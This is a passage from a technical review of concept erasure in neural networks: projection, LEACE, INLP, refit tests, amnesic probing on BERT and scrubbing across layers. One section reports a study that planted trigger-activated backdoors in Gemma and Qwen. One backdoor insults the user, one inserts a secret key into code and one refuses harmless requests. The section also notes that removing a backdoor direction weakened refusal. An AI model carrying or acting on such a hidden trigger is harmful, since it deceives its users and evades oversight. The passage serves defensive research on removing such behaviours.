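This is good evidence that a trained network can use a code that no projection separates. It is weaker evidence about whether decodability implies removability, because linear probes could not decode the sequence from the small networks' states. The larger networks learned linear codes instead. Csordás and colleagues suspect that limited space could produce similar nonlinear codes in transformers, but they did not test any.

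Later work has found nonlinear codes in transformers, though milder ones. Lee and colleagues list circular codes for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and spiral codes for numbers in models that add two-digit numbers. The only onion codes they list are in GRUs.

Projection easily removes a circular code. Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle. Ablating the horizontal direction leaves only each month's height, so months at the same height become indistinguishable while the others remain distinct. Ablating the vertical direction too removes the remaining information about the month. Two directions are therefore enough, though the theorem on linear erasure allows for up to eleven with twelve classes.

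Probes also provide indirect evidence. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) both start from the observation that nonlinear probes can recover attributes such as gender after linear erasure. A nonlinear gate could use that information, but a frozen model's later layers may ignore it. None of these works identifies a language model in which the behavior depends on a nonlinear copy of a concept while a linear copy goes unused, so the two-coordinate example shows only that this is possible.

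### Features that share directions

Projecting out one concept can also damage others when every concept is a simple direction. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that stores more than d features must let some of them overlap, which is called superposition. It works because most features are absent from most inputs, which keeps the interference small most of the time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the network represents each feature linearly and a linear probe can read it.

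Let unit vectors u and v be the directions of features A and B, and let ρ = u·v be the cosine of the angle between them. Projecting out v changes u to u − ρv. The squared length of what is left is

|u − ρv|² = 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ².

With ρ = 0.3, removing B leaves 91 percent of A's squared length, or about 95 percent of its length, so most later computations would probably still work. With ρ = −1, the two features point in opposite directions, so removing B also removes all of A.

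Small losses can add up across many features. If n unit-length features are spread evenly over d dimensions, their squared cosines with any given direction sum to n/d. For 16 features in 4 dimensions, removing one feature's direction therefore takes away a total squared length of 4, of which 1 comes from the target and 3 from features the researcher meant to keep.

An oblique edit can avoid the damage when the overlap is only partial. The edit

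r(h) = h − v · [(v − ρu)·h] / (1 − ρ²)

measures B along the part of v that is perpendicular to u, then subtracts along v itself. Substituting h = v gives 0, and substituting h = u gives u, so B's contribution disappears and A's survives intact. This is the same division of labor as in the LEACE edit.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted* (2026), Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri prove that any linear edit that deletes v and preserves u must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²).

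| Cosine ρ | A's squared length after projecting out B | Least amplification if A is to survive intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.09 |
| −1 | 0 | Impossible |

The edit has to rebuild A from the part that A does not share with B. As the directions converge, that part shrinks, and the edit must amplify it along with any noise it contains. At ρ = −1 there is no such part, so any linear edit removes the same fraction of A as of B.

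### Removing one of two opposite features

Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case in a small trained network that compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature is present in 10 percent of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. They fixed A and B at opposite ends of one axis and trained the output layer to reconstruct all 16 features.

Ignoring the other features, the position on the shared axis is s = x_B − x_A, where x_A and x_B are the strengths of A and B. When only one of the two is present, the output layer can recover B's strength as ReLU(s) and A's as ReLU(−s). For example, B alone at strength 0.5 gives s = 0.5, so the outputs are 0.5 for B and 0 for A. A alone at 0.5 gives s = −0.5, which swaps the outputs. This method fails when both are present, because A at 0.6 with B at 0.3 gives s = −0.3, the same as A alone at 0.3.

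Samanta and colleagues compared several ways to stop the network from reporting B, using the same 30 models each time. They measured detection of B by AUROC, the probability that a random input with B gets a higher B output than a random input without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Intervention | Detection of B (AUROC) | Error on A | Average error on the 15 other features |
|---|---|---|---|
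| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train the output layer to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Projection and LEACE both reduced detection of B to chance and more than doubled the error on A. Given how often A occurs and how strong it is, a network that always reported A as absent would have an error of about 0.041, and both edits left the error on A higher than that. LEACE's guarantee still held, because it does not cover A.

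Dividing the output by 17 makes B's output small without changing how the inputs rank. Anyone who measured only output size would call this a success. In a variant of the network with a smooth output function called GELU, training also shrank the typical B output, from 0.136 to 0.007, but detection barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851.

With the original ReLU output, training suppressed B completely and left A intact. The researchers had frozen the layer that compresses the input, so the hidden activations did not change, and a linear probe on them still detected B with an AUROC of 0.867. Training had mostly pushed B's output below the ReLU's threshold. Restoring one number, B's old bias, brought detection back to 0.820. In a larger set of 100 models, the same repair let the network detect 35.5 percent of inputs with B, and it gave false alarms on 1.09 percent of inputs without B.

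In this network, a projection cannot stop the reporting of B without ruining A, but other edits can. An edit to the hidden numbers can do so if it is nonlinear. For example, replacing s with min(s, 0) makes B's output, ReLU(s), zero for every input and leaves A's output, ReLU(−s), unchanged.

The damage also depends on the network being frozen. When Samanta and colleagues trained the compressing layer along with the output layer, a linear probe's detection of B fell to 0.511 and the average error on the other 15 features fell to 0.0152. Most of the drop in error came from unfreezing the layer, since a control with no penalty on B reached 0.0165, but removing B did not have to hurt the other features.

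This happens because B occurs independently of the other features. Its contribution to the shared space acts as noise when the network reconstructs them, so training reduces it. Training on the other 15 outputs alone, with no penalty on B's output, shrank B's vector from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025. Even then, a more flexible probe built from decision trees detected B with an AUROC of 0.718. Adding a little noise to the hidden numbers reduced this to 0.506, so the remaining trace of B was faint.

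It is hard to know how common opposite pairs are in practice. Samanta and colleagues did 1,200 training runs in which the network learned its own directions. When A and B occurred independently, their directions ended up nearly opposite, with a cosine below −0.9, in 13 of 240 runs. When the two never occurred together, this happened in 116 of 240. The increase makes sense because an opposite pair loses information only when both features are present, but preventing co-occurrence also made each feature somewhat rarer. These are tiny networks trained on artificial data, so the rates are weak evidence about language models.

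Statistical dependence between two concepts is a harder problem than a shared direction. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and 80 percent of harmful requests mention weapons but only 20 percent of harmless ones do. Knowing whether a request mentions weapons is then enough to guess whether it is harmful with 80 percent accuracy, so no edit, linear or otherwise, can preserve all the information about weapons and erase all the information about harm. Simai and colleagues make this point about their own method, which needs the erased concept to be independent of everything worth keeping. In their simulations, a slight dependence caused only a slight loss.

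How much erasure harms other tasks may also depend on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that nonlinear erasure did less harm when they applied it to representations from more capable language models. They attribute this to better separation between concepts.

### A planted trigger that overlaps refusal

Overlap caused practical damage in two language models with about four billion parameters each, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted backdoors in both models, which are behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. One backdoor made the model reply "You are stupid!" to ordinary requests that contained the trigger. The concept here is the presence of the trigger, and the behavior is the insult.

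Kim and colleagues estimated a direction for the backdoor and edited the model's weights so that the edited layers could no longer write along it. This removed almost all of the insults but also unintentionally made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. A second edit removed the backdoor direction while preserving four directions associated with refusal.

| Model | Edit | Triggered prompts that still produced the insult | Change in harmful responses, in percentage points |
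|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 100% | – |
| Gemma | Plain removal | 5.5% | +14.01 |
| Gemma | Removal with refusal preserved | 3.0% | +5.83 |
| Qwen | None | 100% | – |
| Qwen | Plain removal | 2.5% | +12.77 |
| Qwen | Removal with refusal preserved | 2.0% | +3.96 |

The harmful-response figures come from 749 harmful requests. The protection resembles SPLICE, an edit from Holstege and colleagues that erases one label while preserving another. Protection cut the increase by more than half in both models, so overlap with refusal probably caused much of the damage. The rest of the increase either had another cause or came from parts of refusal that the four directions did not capture.

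Checking only the main refusal direction would have missed the problem, because its cosine with the backdoor direction averaged just 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen. By the 1 − ρ² formula, plain removal would leave about 99 and 92 percent of the main refusal direction's squared length. But the closest direction in the four-dimensional refusal subspace had a cosine of 0.40 with the backdoor direction in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen, so it would keep only about 84 and 65 percent. Protecting the main refusal direction alone did little for Gemma, where harmful responses still rose by 11.62 points.

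The formula predicts the amount of damage poorly, though. Qwen had the larger overlap but the smaller increase in harmful responses. With a different trigger for the same insult, Qwen's rate of harmful responses fell by 28.52 points after the protected edit. The side effects can evidently improve or worsen safety, and a result for one trigger may not be typical.

The planted behavior was largely removable in every one of these cases, but removing it without harming refusal became harder as the two overlapped more. A backdoor that inserted a secret key into code had an average cosine of 0.19 with Gemma's refusal subspace and 0.17 with Qwen's, and the protected edit eliminated it in both models. Another backdoor, which made the models refuse harmless requests, had cosines of 0.62 and 0.86. Depending on the trigger, the protected edit left between 0 and 6.5 percent of the triggered refusals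 in Gemma and between 11.5 and 15.5 percent in Qwen. Kim and colleagues say they expected this, because the direction they wanted to delete was largely the refusal behavior they wanted to keep.

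## Networks trained on tasks with known internal states

For some tasks, researchers know which variable a network must compute. For example, a network that reads a string of zeros and ones and correctly reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even must compute that bit. Training still determines how the network stores the bit, but a researcher can calculate the correct value at every step and check any edit against it. Refusal is harder to check this way because harmfulness labels are judgments, and nobody knows exactly which variable a chat model has to compute before it refuses.

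Jiang trained small networks on three tasks of this kind.

| Task | What the network reports after each token | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether the number of ones so far is odd or even | 1, 0, 1, 1 → odd, odd, even, odd | 2 |
| Permutation composition | The order of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations | swap, swap → swapped, original order | 6 |
| Bracket depth | How many brackets are open, up to ten | ( [ ] ( → 1, 2, 1, 2 | 11 |

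Jiang compared five architectures: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two older recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU). All but the transformer carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Jiang trained each architecture on each task with four random seeds, for a total of 60 networks. The networks had four layers and 128-dimensional activations, and they learned from 50,000 sequences of 40 tokens.

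Linear probes decoded the required variable almost perfectly in nearly every combination. The lowest accuracy was 93.8 percent, for permutations in the transformer. Jiang also trained probes on labels shuffled between sequences, a variant of Hewitt and Liang's control task. Those probes scored within a quarter of a percentage point of the baseline, so memorization does not explain the real probes' accuracy.

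### The refit test

After deleting a probe's direction, researchers usually measure the network's performance right away. In the refit test, they first train a new probe from scratch on the edited activations, using the same procedure as before. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the edit has not removed the concept.

In Mamba networks trained on parity, a probe at the last layer scored 0.987 before the deletion, and a new probe scored 0.988 after it. In transformers trained on bracket depth, both probes at the first layer scored 1.000. After one deletion, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 networks. The other two were Mamba networks trained on parity, and only one of them changed substantially.

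Deleting more of the probe's directions did not help. The weight vectors span five directions in a probe for six orderings and ten in a probe for eleven depths. Jiang deleted all of these directions at once, but new probes still recovered the ordering or depth. Deleting five or ten directions would have been enough for linear erasure if they had been the differences between class means, so the edit failed because it deleted the wrong directions rather than too few.

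The refit results make it hard to interpret a change in task performance after a single deletion, and Jiang's figures for that change are inconsistent. The main text of *Refit the Probe* reports a relative loss of at most 4.9 percent on parity and permutations, while an appendix reports drops of 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer on parity. The effect of one deletion on these networks' performance is therefore uncertain, but the refit results do not depend on it.

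Deleting a probe's direction can also reduce accuracy only slightly because of how the probe was fit. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same spread before fitting. Suppose one coordinate has a spread of 10 and another a spread of 0.1, and the probe weights them equally after rescaling. In the original units, the weights are 0.1 and 10, so the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the coordinate that barely varies, and deleting it changes the activations very little. Jiang found such a case in a larger, pretrained Mamba model that had learned parity. The activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and deleting it reduced the model's accuracy by 0.02 percent.

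The probe and the edit must also act on the same activations, which is easy to get wrong in Mamba. Each block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and the two must be added. A researcher who takes only the returned stream reads it one block too early. Near either end of the network, the relative difference between that vector and the correct one is more than 90 percent.

### Deleting a subspace

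To make the variable unreadable, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the deletion and the refit. The procedure stopped when a new probe did no better than chance or when it had deleted 100 of the 128 directions. Jiang then deleted the whole collected subspace inside the running network and measured

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

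If accuracy on parity falls from 100 to 60 percent, for example, the relative drop is 0.8, because guessing already scores 50 percent.

Deleting 100 directions could break a network regardless of what they contain. Jiang therefore also deleted random subspaces of the same size. These are the averages for parity:

| Network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy afterward (chance is 50%) | Relative drop | Relative drop, random subspaces |
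|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 100 | 64.6% | 0.779 | 0.024 |

On permutations, the relative drop was between 0.85 and 0.98 in all five architectures. In nine of the ten combinations of these two tasks and five architectures, deleting the subspace removed 0.78 to 0.98 of the network's accuracy above chance, while deleting random subspaces removed at most 0.039. The networks depended on something in the subspaces that INLP found.

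A network can still compute parity after losing 100 random directions out of 128. Deleting that many random directions leaves, on average, 28/128 (about 22 percent) of the squared length of any given direction, and this weakened signal is evidently enough for these networks. INLP leaves much less because it deletes the directions that carry the signal.

The LSTM result complicates Jiang's interpretation. After 100 deletions, a new probe could still decode parity with 85.9 percent accuracy, but the network had lost almost all of its ability to report it. By Jiang's own standard, this does not test whether the network needs parity, because parity was still available, even though the frozen network could not use what remained. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and architecture, at least some networks reached the limit of 100 deletions before the variable could no longer be decoded.

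Bracket depth is harder to assess because INLP reached the limit in every network, and deleting random subspaces of 100 directions also did damage, with relative drops between 0.31 and 0.64. Jiang therefore compared INLP with random deletion at 32 directions. The transformer lost 0.83 of its accuracy above chance to INLP and 0.04 to random deletion. The two state-space models lost 0.56 and 0.67 to INLP and 0.03 or less to random deletion. The evidence for the recurrent networks is weaker. The LSTM lost 0.57 to INLP and 0.28 to random deletion.

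### A network that kept its accuracy

Mamba's drop on parity averaged 0.46 but varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.40. In one of the four networks, parity appeared to be linearly unreadable after only 23 INLP deletions, which brought a new probe down to 51.4 percent, yet the network's performance on the task did not fall at all.

This resembles the two-coordinate network that kept refusing after a perfect linear erasure because a nonlinear gate read a second copy of the concept. But Jiang made this edit after the last of the four layers, where little computation remains. The small network probably has only a normalization step and the output layer after that point, as does the pretrained Mamba model Jiang also studied.

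If so, a nonlinear gate is an unlikely explanation. The output layer scores "odd" and "even", and the network reports whichever scores higher. The difference between the scores is a linear function of the normalized activation. Normalization divides the activation by a positive number, which does not change the sign of a linear score. So, apart from the effect of any constant term, the network's answer is a linear classification of the edited activation. Since the answers were still correct, an accurate linear classifier existed and the new probe failed to find it.

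A fitted probe can fail this way because it minimizes a loss rather than the number of errors, as happened with the long-tailed scores earlier. Jiang's probes also had a penalty on large weights, which can hide a weak signal. Using the network's own output layer as a probe on the edited activations would show whether either explanation is right.

Jiang does not treat this network as evidence of a special property of Mamba, because results for other networks also varied widely between seeds. It is one network out of 60, and its result may reflect the refit test more than how Mamba stores parity. Although a new probe's success proves that the concept is still there, failure is weaker evidence that it is gone.

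### Why a hundred deletions do not mean a hundred dimensions

INLP made between 66 and 100 deletions on average and often still had not removed parity. *LEACE* proves that k − 1 directions are always enough to erase a concept with k classes. Parity has two classes, so one direction is enough, and the number of deletions INLP made does not imply that the networks store parity in dozens of separate places.

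INLP is slow because it deletes the directions that best predict the concept, which can be poor choices. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced the method, noted that one deletion is usually not enough, since several directions can each capture part of the concept. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) proves that INLP does not generally find the smallest set of directions that removes the concept. For linear regression, the best direction to delete is the covariance between activations and concept, but INLP starts with the best predictor's weights. That predictor gives little weight to directions that vary a lot for other reasons, even when one of them is the direction that should be deleted.

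Suppose that each probe's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the remaining covariance. Deleting that direction removes 0.2² = 4 percent of the covariance's squared length, so 0.96⁵⁰ or 13 percent is left after 50 rounds, and 1.7 percent after 100. If the activations contain little noise along the remaining covariance, a new probe may still read the concept. The covariance was a single direction throughout, so deleting it in the first round would have removed all of it.

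*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) gives a related explanation for support vector machines, the classifiers that INLP originally used. These classifiers separate two classes by the widest possible gap, so their direction depends mainly on the points near the boundary. Deleting that direction guarantees that no linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but the next one may still make very few mistakes. The difference between the class means depends on every point. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, deleting this one direction achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds.

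INLP's extra deletions also had side effects, such as better scores on a word-similarity test. The researchers reproduced these effects by deleting random directions along with the mean-difference direction.

*Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations with 16 and 32 dimensions. One round of INLP left a visible excess compared with deleting the right direction. Four rounds shrank the excess but had four times the overhead.

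Jiang's networks allow an even simpler check. In most of the parity networks, the edit came after the last layer. If only normalization and a linear output layer follow, the choice between "odd" and "even" depends on a single direction, the difference between the output layer's two weight vectors. Deleting that direction would make the network give the same answer every time, so the behavior would be linearly removable even though a probe could remain accurate afterward. For the six orderings, deleting five such differences would be enough.

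So a successful refit does not prove that a network stores a second copy of the concept. A single signal can support many accurate probes if there is little noise, and deleting one probe's direction leaves most of the signal intact. The example h = (y, y) can mislead because its two coordinates look like two copies, even though its class means differ along only one direction. Showing that a network has a redundant pathway requires showing that the network can *use* what remains. In the LSTM, a probe could read what remained, but it was nearly useless to the network.

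A useful next experiment would delete the mean differences, then measure the accuracy of both the refitted probe and the network. Adding random deletions until the total matches INLP's, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues did, would also be useful. A large drop in accuracy after deleting only one direction would be much better evidence that the network depends on parity than the same drop after deleting 100.

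### Probe directions in a puzzle-solving network

Sudoku also has known internal variables, though a solver need not use all of them. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by revising its answer over 16 steps. The network keeps two internal states, called high-level and low-level, each with 512 numbers per grid cell.

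Linear probes could read many properties of the puzzle from both states. At the last step, a probe on the high-level state identified the digit in a Sudoku cell with 98.9 percent accuracy and detected whether the digit broke a row, column or box rule with about 88 percent accuracy. A probe for whether a cell was correct scored 82.5 percent, which is less impressive because the network fills in about 82 percent of cells correctly, so always guessing "correct" would do about as well. The maze results need a similar comparison. Probes for whether the network had found a valid path scored 95.7 and 92.1 percent on the two states, while always guessing that it had would score 92.4 percent.

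Rodrigues and Kang then deleted the probes' directions from the running network. Performance on Sudoku and mazes changed little, about as much as when they deleted the same number of random directions. Editing the whole high-level state had far larger effects. Setting it to zero at the last step lowered Sudoku accuracy by 26.0 percentage points, and replacing it with the state from a different puzzle lowered accuracy by 66.7 points.

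The researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, but removing 50 random features lowered it by about 3.4. They conclude from all these experiments that the network's computation is distributed across the state and that the probe directions have no special causal role.

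The second conclusion is sound for those particular directions, but it does not follow that the network ignores the rules of Sudoku, because Rodrigues and Kang report no refit test. Their data suggest that such a test would have found the information still there. When they trained the rule-violation probes with five random seeds on the same network, the directions for a given rule had an average pairwise cosine of about 0.71. Deleting one probe's direction would therefore leave about half the squared length of another's (1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.5). For dead ends in mazes, the average cosine on the high-level state was only 0.02, so deleting one direction would barely affect another. Some of that instability may be noise in the probes, but it means that no single probe direction represents the concept well.

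### A placebo direction in chess

Random directions are a useful control for general damage but a weak test of whether an effect is specific to one concept. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that chooses moves without searching ahead. The concept is an absolute pin, where a piece cannot legally move because that would expose its king to attack. A linear probe detected pins much better than the baselines did, including a probe on an untrained network.

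Changing the activations along the mean-difference direction for pins altered the network's estimate of how good the position was. The researchers also tested a placebo direction, for the broader concept of a king standing in line with a bishop, rook or queen. At the same strength, the placebo had a larger effect, even though it was almost perpendicular to the pin direction. The pin edit also rarely changed the move the network recommended, so these results are weak evidence that the network uses its representation of pins.

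These edits changed a direction's value without removing the direction, so they do not test whether the network needs to represent pins. They do expose a gap in the other experiments, because a network may be sensitive to many meaningful directions, and intervening on any of them would have a larger effect than intervening on a random one. In Jiang's networks, a stronger control would delete a subspace of the same size that encodes something else, such as sequence position. Without that control, the large drops show that the deleted directions matter to the network, but part of the damage may come from other information they carry.

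Something similar happened in another chess-network project, which studied a single attention head, one of the components that move information between positions. Earlier causal tests had suggested that the head detected knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* reports that more carefully designed probes overturned this account and that the head mostly suppresses pointless knight moves.

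### Larger networks

Jiang repeated the parity and bracket experiments on two pretrained language models with 768-dimensional activations, Pythia (160 million parameters) and Mamba (130 million). Jiang replaced their input and output layers and fine-tuned them on the tasks, then allowed INLP up to 256 deletions.

| Task | Model | New probe's accuracy afterward (chance) | Relative drop | Relative drop, random subspaces |
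|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia | 53.8% (50%) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba | 63.5% (50%) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia | 42.0% (9.1%) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 49.2% (9.1%) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The parity results agree with those from the small networks, but the erasure was mostly incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned networks reached chance within the limit, and the standard deviation for Pythia on parity was 0.35. Jiang takes the slow progress as a sign that wider networks store the variable more redundantly. It could also mean that INLP is less efficient in a wider space, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

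Deleting a probe's direction did the most damage at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate. For bracket depth, the probe on Mamba was most accurate at the last layer, at 99.0 percent, but deleting its direction there removed less than 1 percent of the model's accuracy above chance. Deleting the probe direction four layers earlier removed 46 percent. In Pythia, the most damaging deletion was also four layers before the most accurate probe. In the chess study, too, probes and edits worked best at different layers. Probe accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to which layer to edit.

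Results from these networks do not establish what would happen with refusal. In Jiang's tasks, the variable is also the answer, so the last layers must represent it in a form the output layer can use. A chat model does not have to report whether a request is harmful, and it may combine harmfulness with other information before responding. Jiang also edited one layer at a time, which provides little evidence about routes that bypass the edited layer.

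One of Jiang's own findings also failed to carry over to larger models. Some four-layer transformers learned to output the type of the innermost open bracket, and others learned to output the nesting depth from the same strings. A third-layer probe for bracket type was 96 percent accurate on the first group and 54 percent accurate on the second (chance was 50 percent). At 1.4 billion parameters, the difference disappeared when Jiang compared models that were equally good at their tasks.

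## Erasing concepts from pretrained models

A network that outputs parity correctly must compute it, but nobody knows in advance which concepts a language model needs to predict words. Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept by erasing it and checking whether the predictions get worse. If they do, and a random deletion of the same size does little harm, the model probably used something that the edit removed. If the predictions don't change, either the model does not use the concept or the edit left enough of it for the model to use.

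### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this method to BERT, which predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They erased six properties of words from BERT's last layer: coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, grammatical role (the dependency label), named-entity type, and whether the word starts or ends a phrase. They ran INLP until new probes failed, then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

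| Property | Probe accuracy before the edit (most common label) | Directions deleted, out of 768 | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
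| Phrase start | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any edit, BERT predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly. The task was easy because BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

Erasing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by fewer than 5. This is convincing evidence that BERT needs part-of-speech information. The evidence for dependency labels is not convincing, although Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs them too. INLP deleted 738 of 768 directions to erase the labels, and deleting that many random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. In a second test, which hid the word BERT had to predict, both deletions left accuracy at 4.67 percent.

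Another control supports the same conclusion. The researchers attached the correct label to each edited activation and retrained the prediction step to test whether the missing label explained the loss of accuracy. Accuracy returned to at least 92 percent for five of the properties but only to 74 percent for dependency labels, so the edit that removed dependency labels had removed other information too.

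The errors after part-of-speech erasure are also what we would expect if BERT had lost part-of-speech information. With the target word hidden, BERT's accuracy fell from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 percent on determiners, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. It replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it.

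Elazar and colleagues also found practically no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure across six properties (p = 0.87). This became the paper's best-known claim, but six properties are very few, and the result depends on how one scores the probes. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, but it is only 7 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. If we rank the probes by their margin over that baseline instead, the rank correlation with the drop in word accuracy is 0.77, though this is still not statistically significant.

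Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model need not use information that a probe can decode. The probes beat the baseline by about 25 points, but erasing the boundaries did not hurt the model's performance.

### How later layers can rebuild a concept

Elazar and colleagues made these edits after BERT's last layer, so only the word-prediction step followed. An edit in the middle of the network is followed by many layers that could restore the concept.

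To test this, they erased coarse part of speech at one layer of BERT and trained new probes on each later layer. When BERT could see every word, the later probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual after edits in the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less accurate after edits in the remaining layers. BERT recovered much of the erased information when enough layers remained after the edit.

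One possible source is information encoded nonlinearly at the same token, which INLP does not remove. The other is the rest of the sentence, because attention copies information between tokens.

Suppose each word has a label z, which is 1 for nouns and 0 for other words, and that neighboring labels are independent. Suppose also that the activation at position t stores the word's own label and the next word's:

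h_t = (z_t, z_{t+1})

BERT could compute this because it attends in both directions. The mean difference for a word's own label is (1, 0), so projecting it out at every position leaves (0, z_{t+1}). No probe, linear or nonlinear, can then recover a word's label from that word's activation. But the previous word's activation is (0, z_t), and an attention head in the next layer can copy its second coordinate to position t, which makes the label linearly decodable again.

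The edit met the linear erasure theorem's condition on the covariance between h_t and z_t but did not change the covariance between h_{t−1} and z_t.

A chat model reads from left to right and begins its reply after the last token of the prompt. If a request mentions a "nerve agent" early on and an engineer erases harmfulness only at the last token, the next layer can copy that information back from "agent". Editing every token at that layer prevents this only if the edit also removes the information in the form the other tokens store it.

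We can't tell from the BERT experiment which source mattered. The researchers didn't edit the special tokens at the beginning and end of each text, so those may also have carried some of the information. Blocking attention between tokens after the edit would help separate the explanations.

Later layers do not always recover an erased concept. When the researchers hid the target word and erased part-of-speech information at the second layer, probes on later layers scored only 33 to 42 percent, while always guessing the most common label would score 32 percent.

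### Erasing at every layer

The obvious remedy is to erase the concept again after each layer that might have rebuilt it. INLP is unsuitable because it deletes so many directions that, according to *LEACE*, using it at several layers makes a transformer produce gibberish. The LEACE edit deletes far fewer, so *LEACE* could apply it at every layer, from first to last, in a procedure called concept scrubbing. Concept scrubbing fits each edit to the output of the layers already edited, so it also erases whatever linear information those layers have rebuilt.

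"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" scrubs part-of-speech information from seven language models and measures the loss in bits per byte of text. One extra bit per byte means the model gives each byte half as much probability on average. The control deletes random subspaces of the same size at every layer. The paper also tests SAL, an older method that erases the same linear information but does not adjust for correlations between features.

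| Model | No edit | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
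| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's overall frequency. Perplexity, the more familiar measure, is 2 to the power of the loss, so LLaMA 7B's perplexity per byte rose from 1.6 to 3.3 under LEACE.

Random deletion had almost no effect, so these models depend on the directions that carry part of speech. It is less certain how much they depend on part of speech itself. SAL and LEACE both erase part of speech, but SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04. The extra 1.5 bits must come from other damage that the random control did not detect.

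LEACE probably does some damage of this kind too. Three of the four Pythia models performed worse than the predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use the topic and the preceding words, so it should outperform that predictor. The edits probably produced activations that the frozen layers could not process properly.

The choice of erasure method can also change the conclusion about where a model uses a concept. When the researchers repeated amnesic probing on BERT one layer at a time, erasing part of speech with INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP deleted hundreds of directions, so its peak at layer 6 may have little to do with part of speech.

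Single edits in early layers have only a mild effect, which fits the idea that later layers rebuild the concept. The scrubbing results can't confirm this, because they come from different models. Part of speech is also so broad a concept that almost every prediction depends on it. *LEACE* calls for tests that use much narrower concepts and measure behavior. Harmfulness would be a good candidate.

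### Completeness and selectivity

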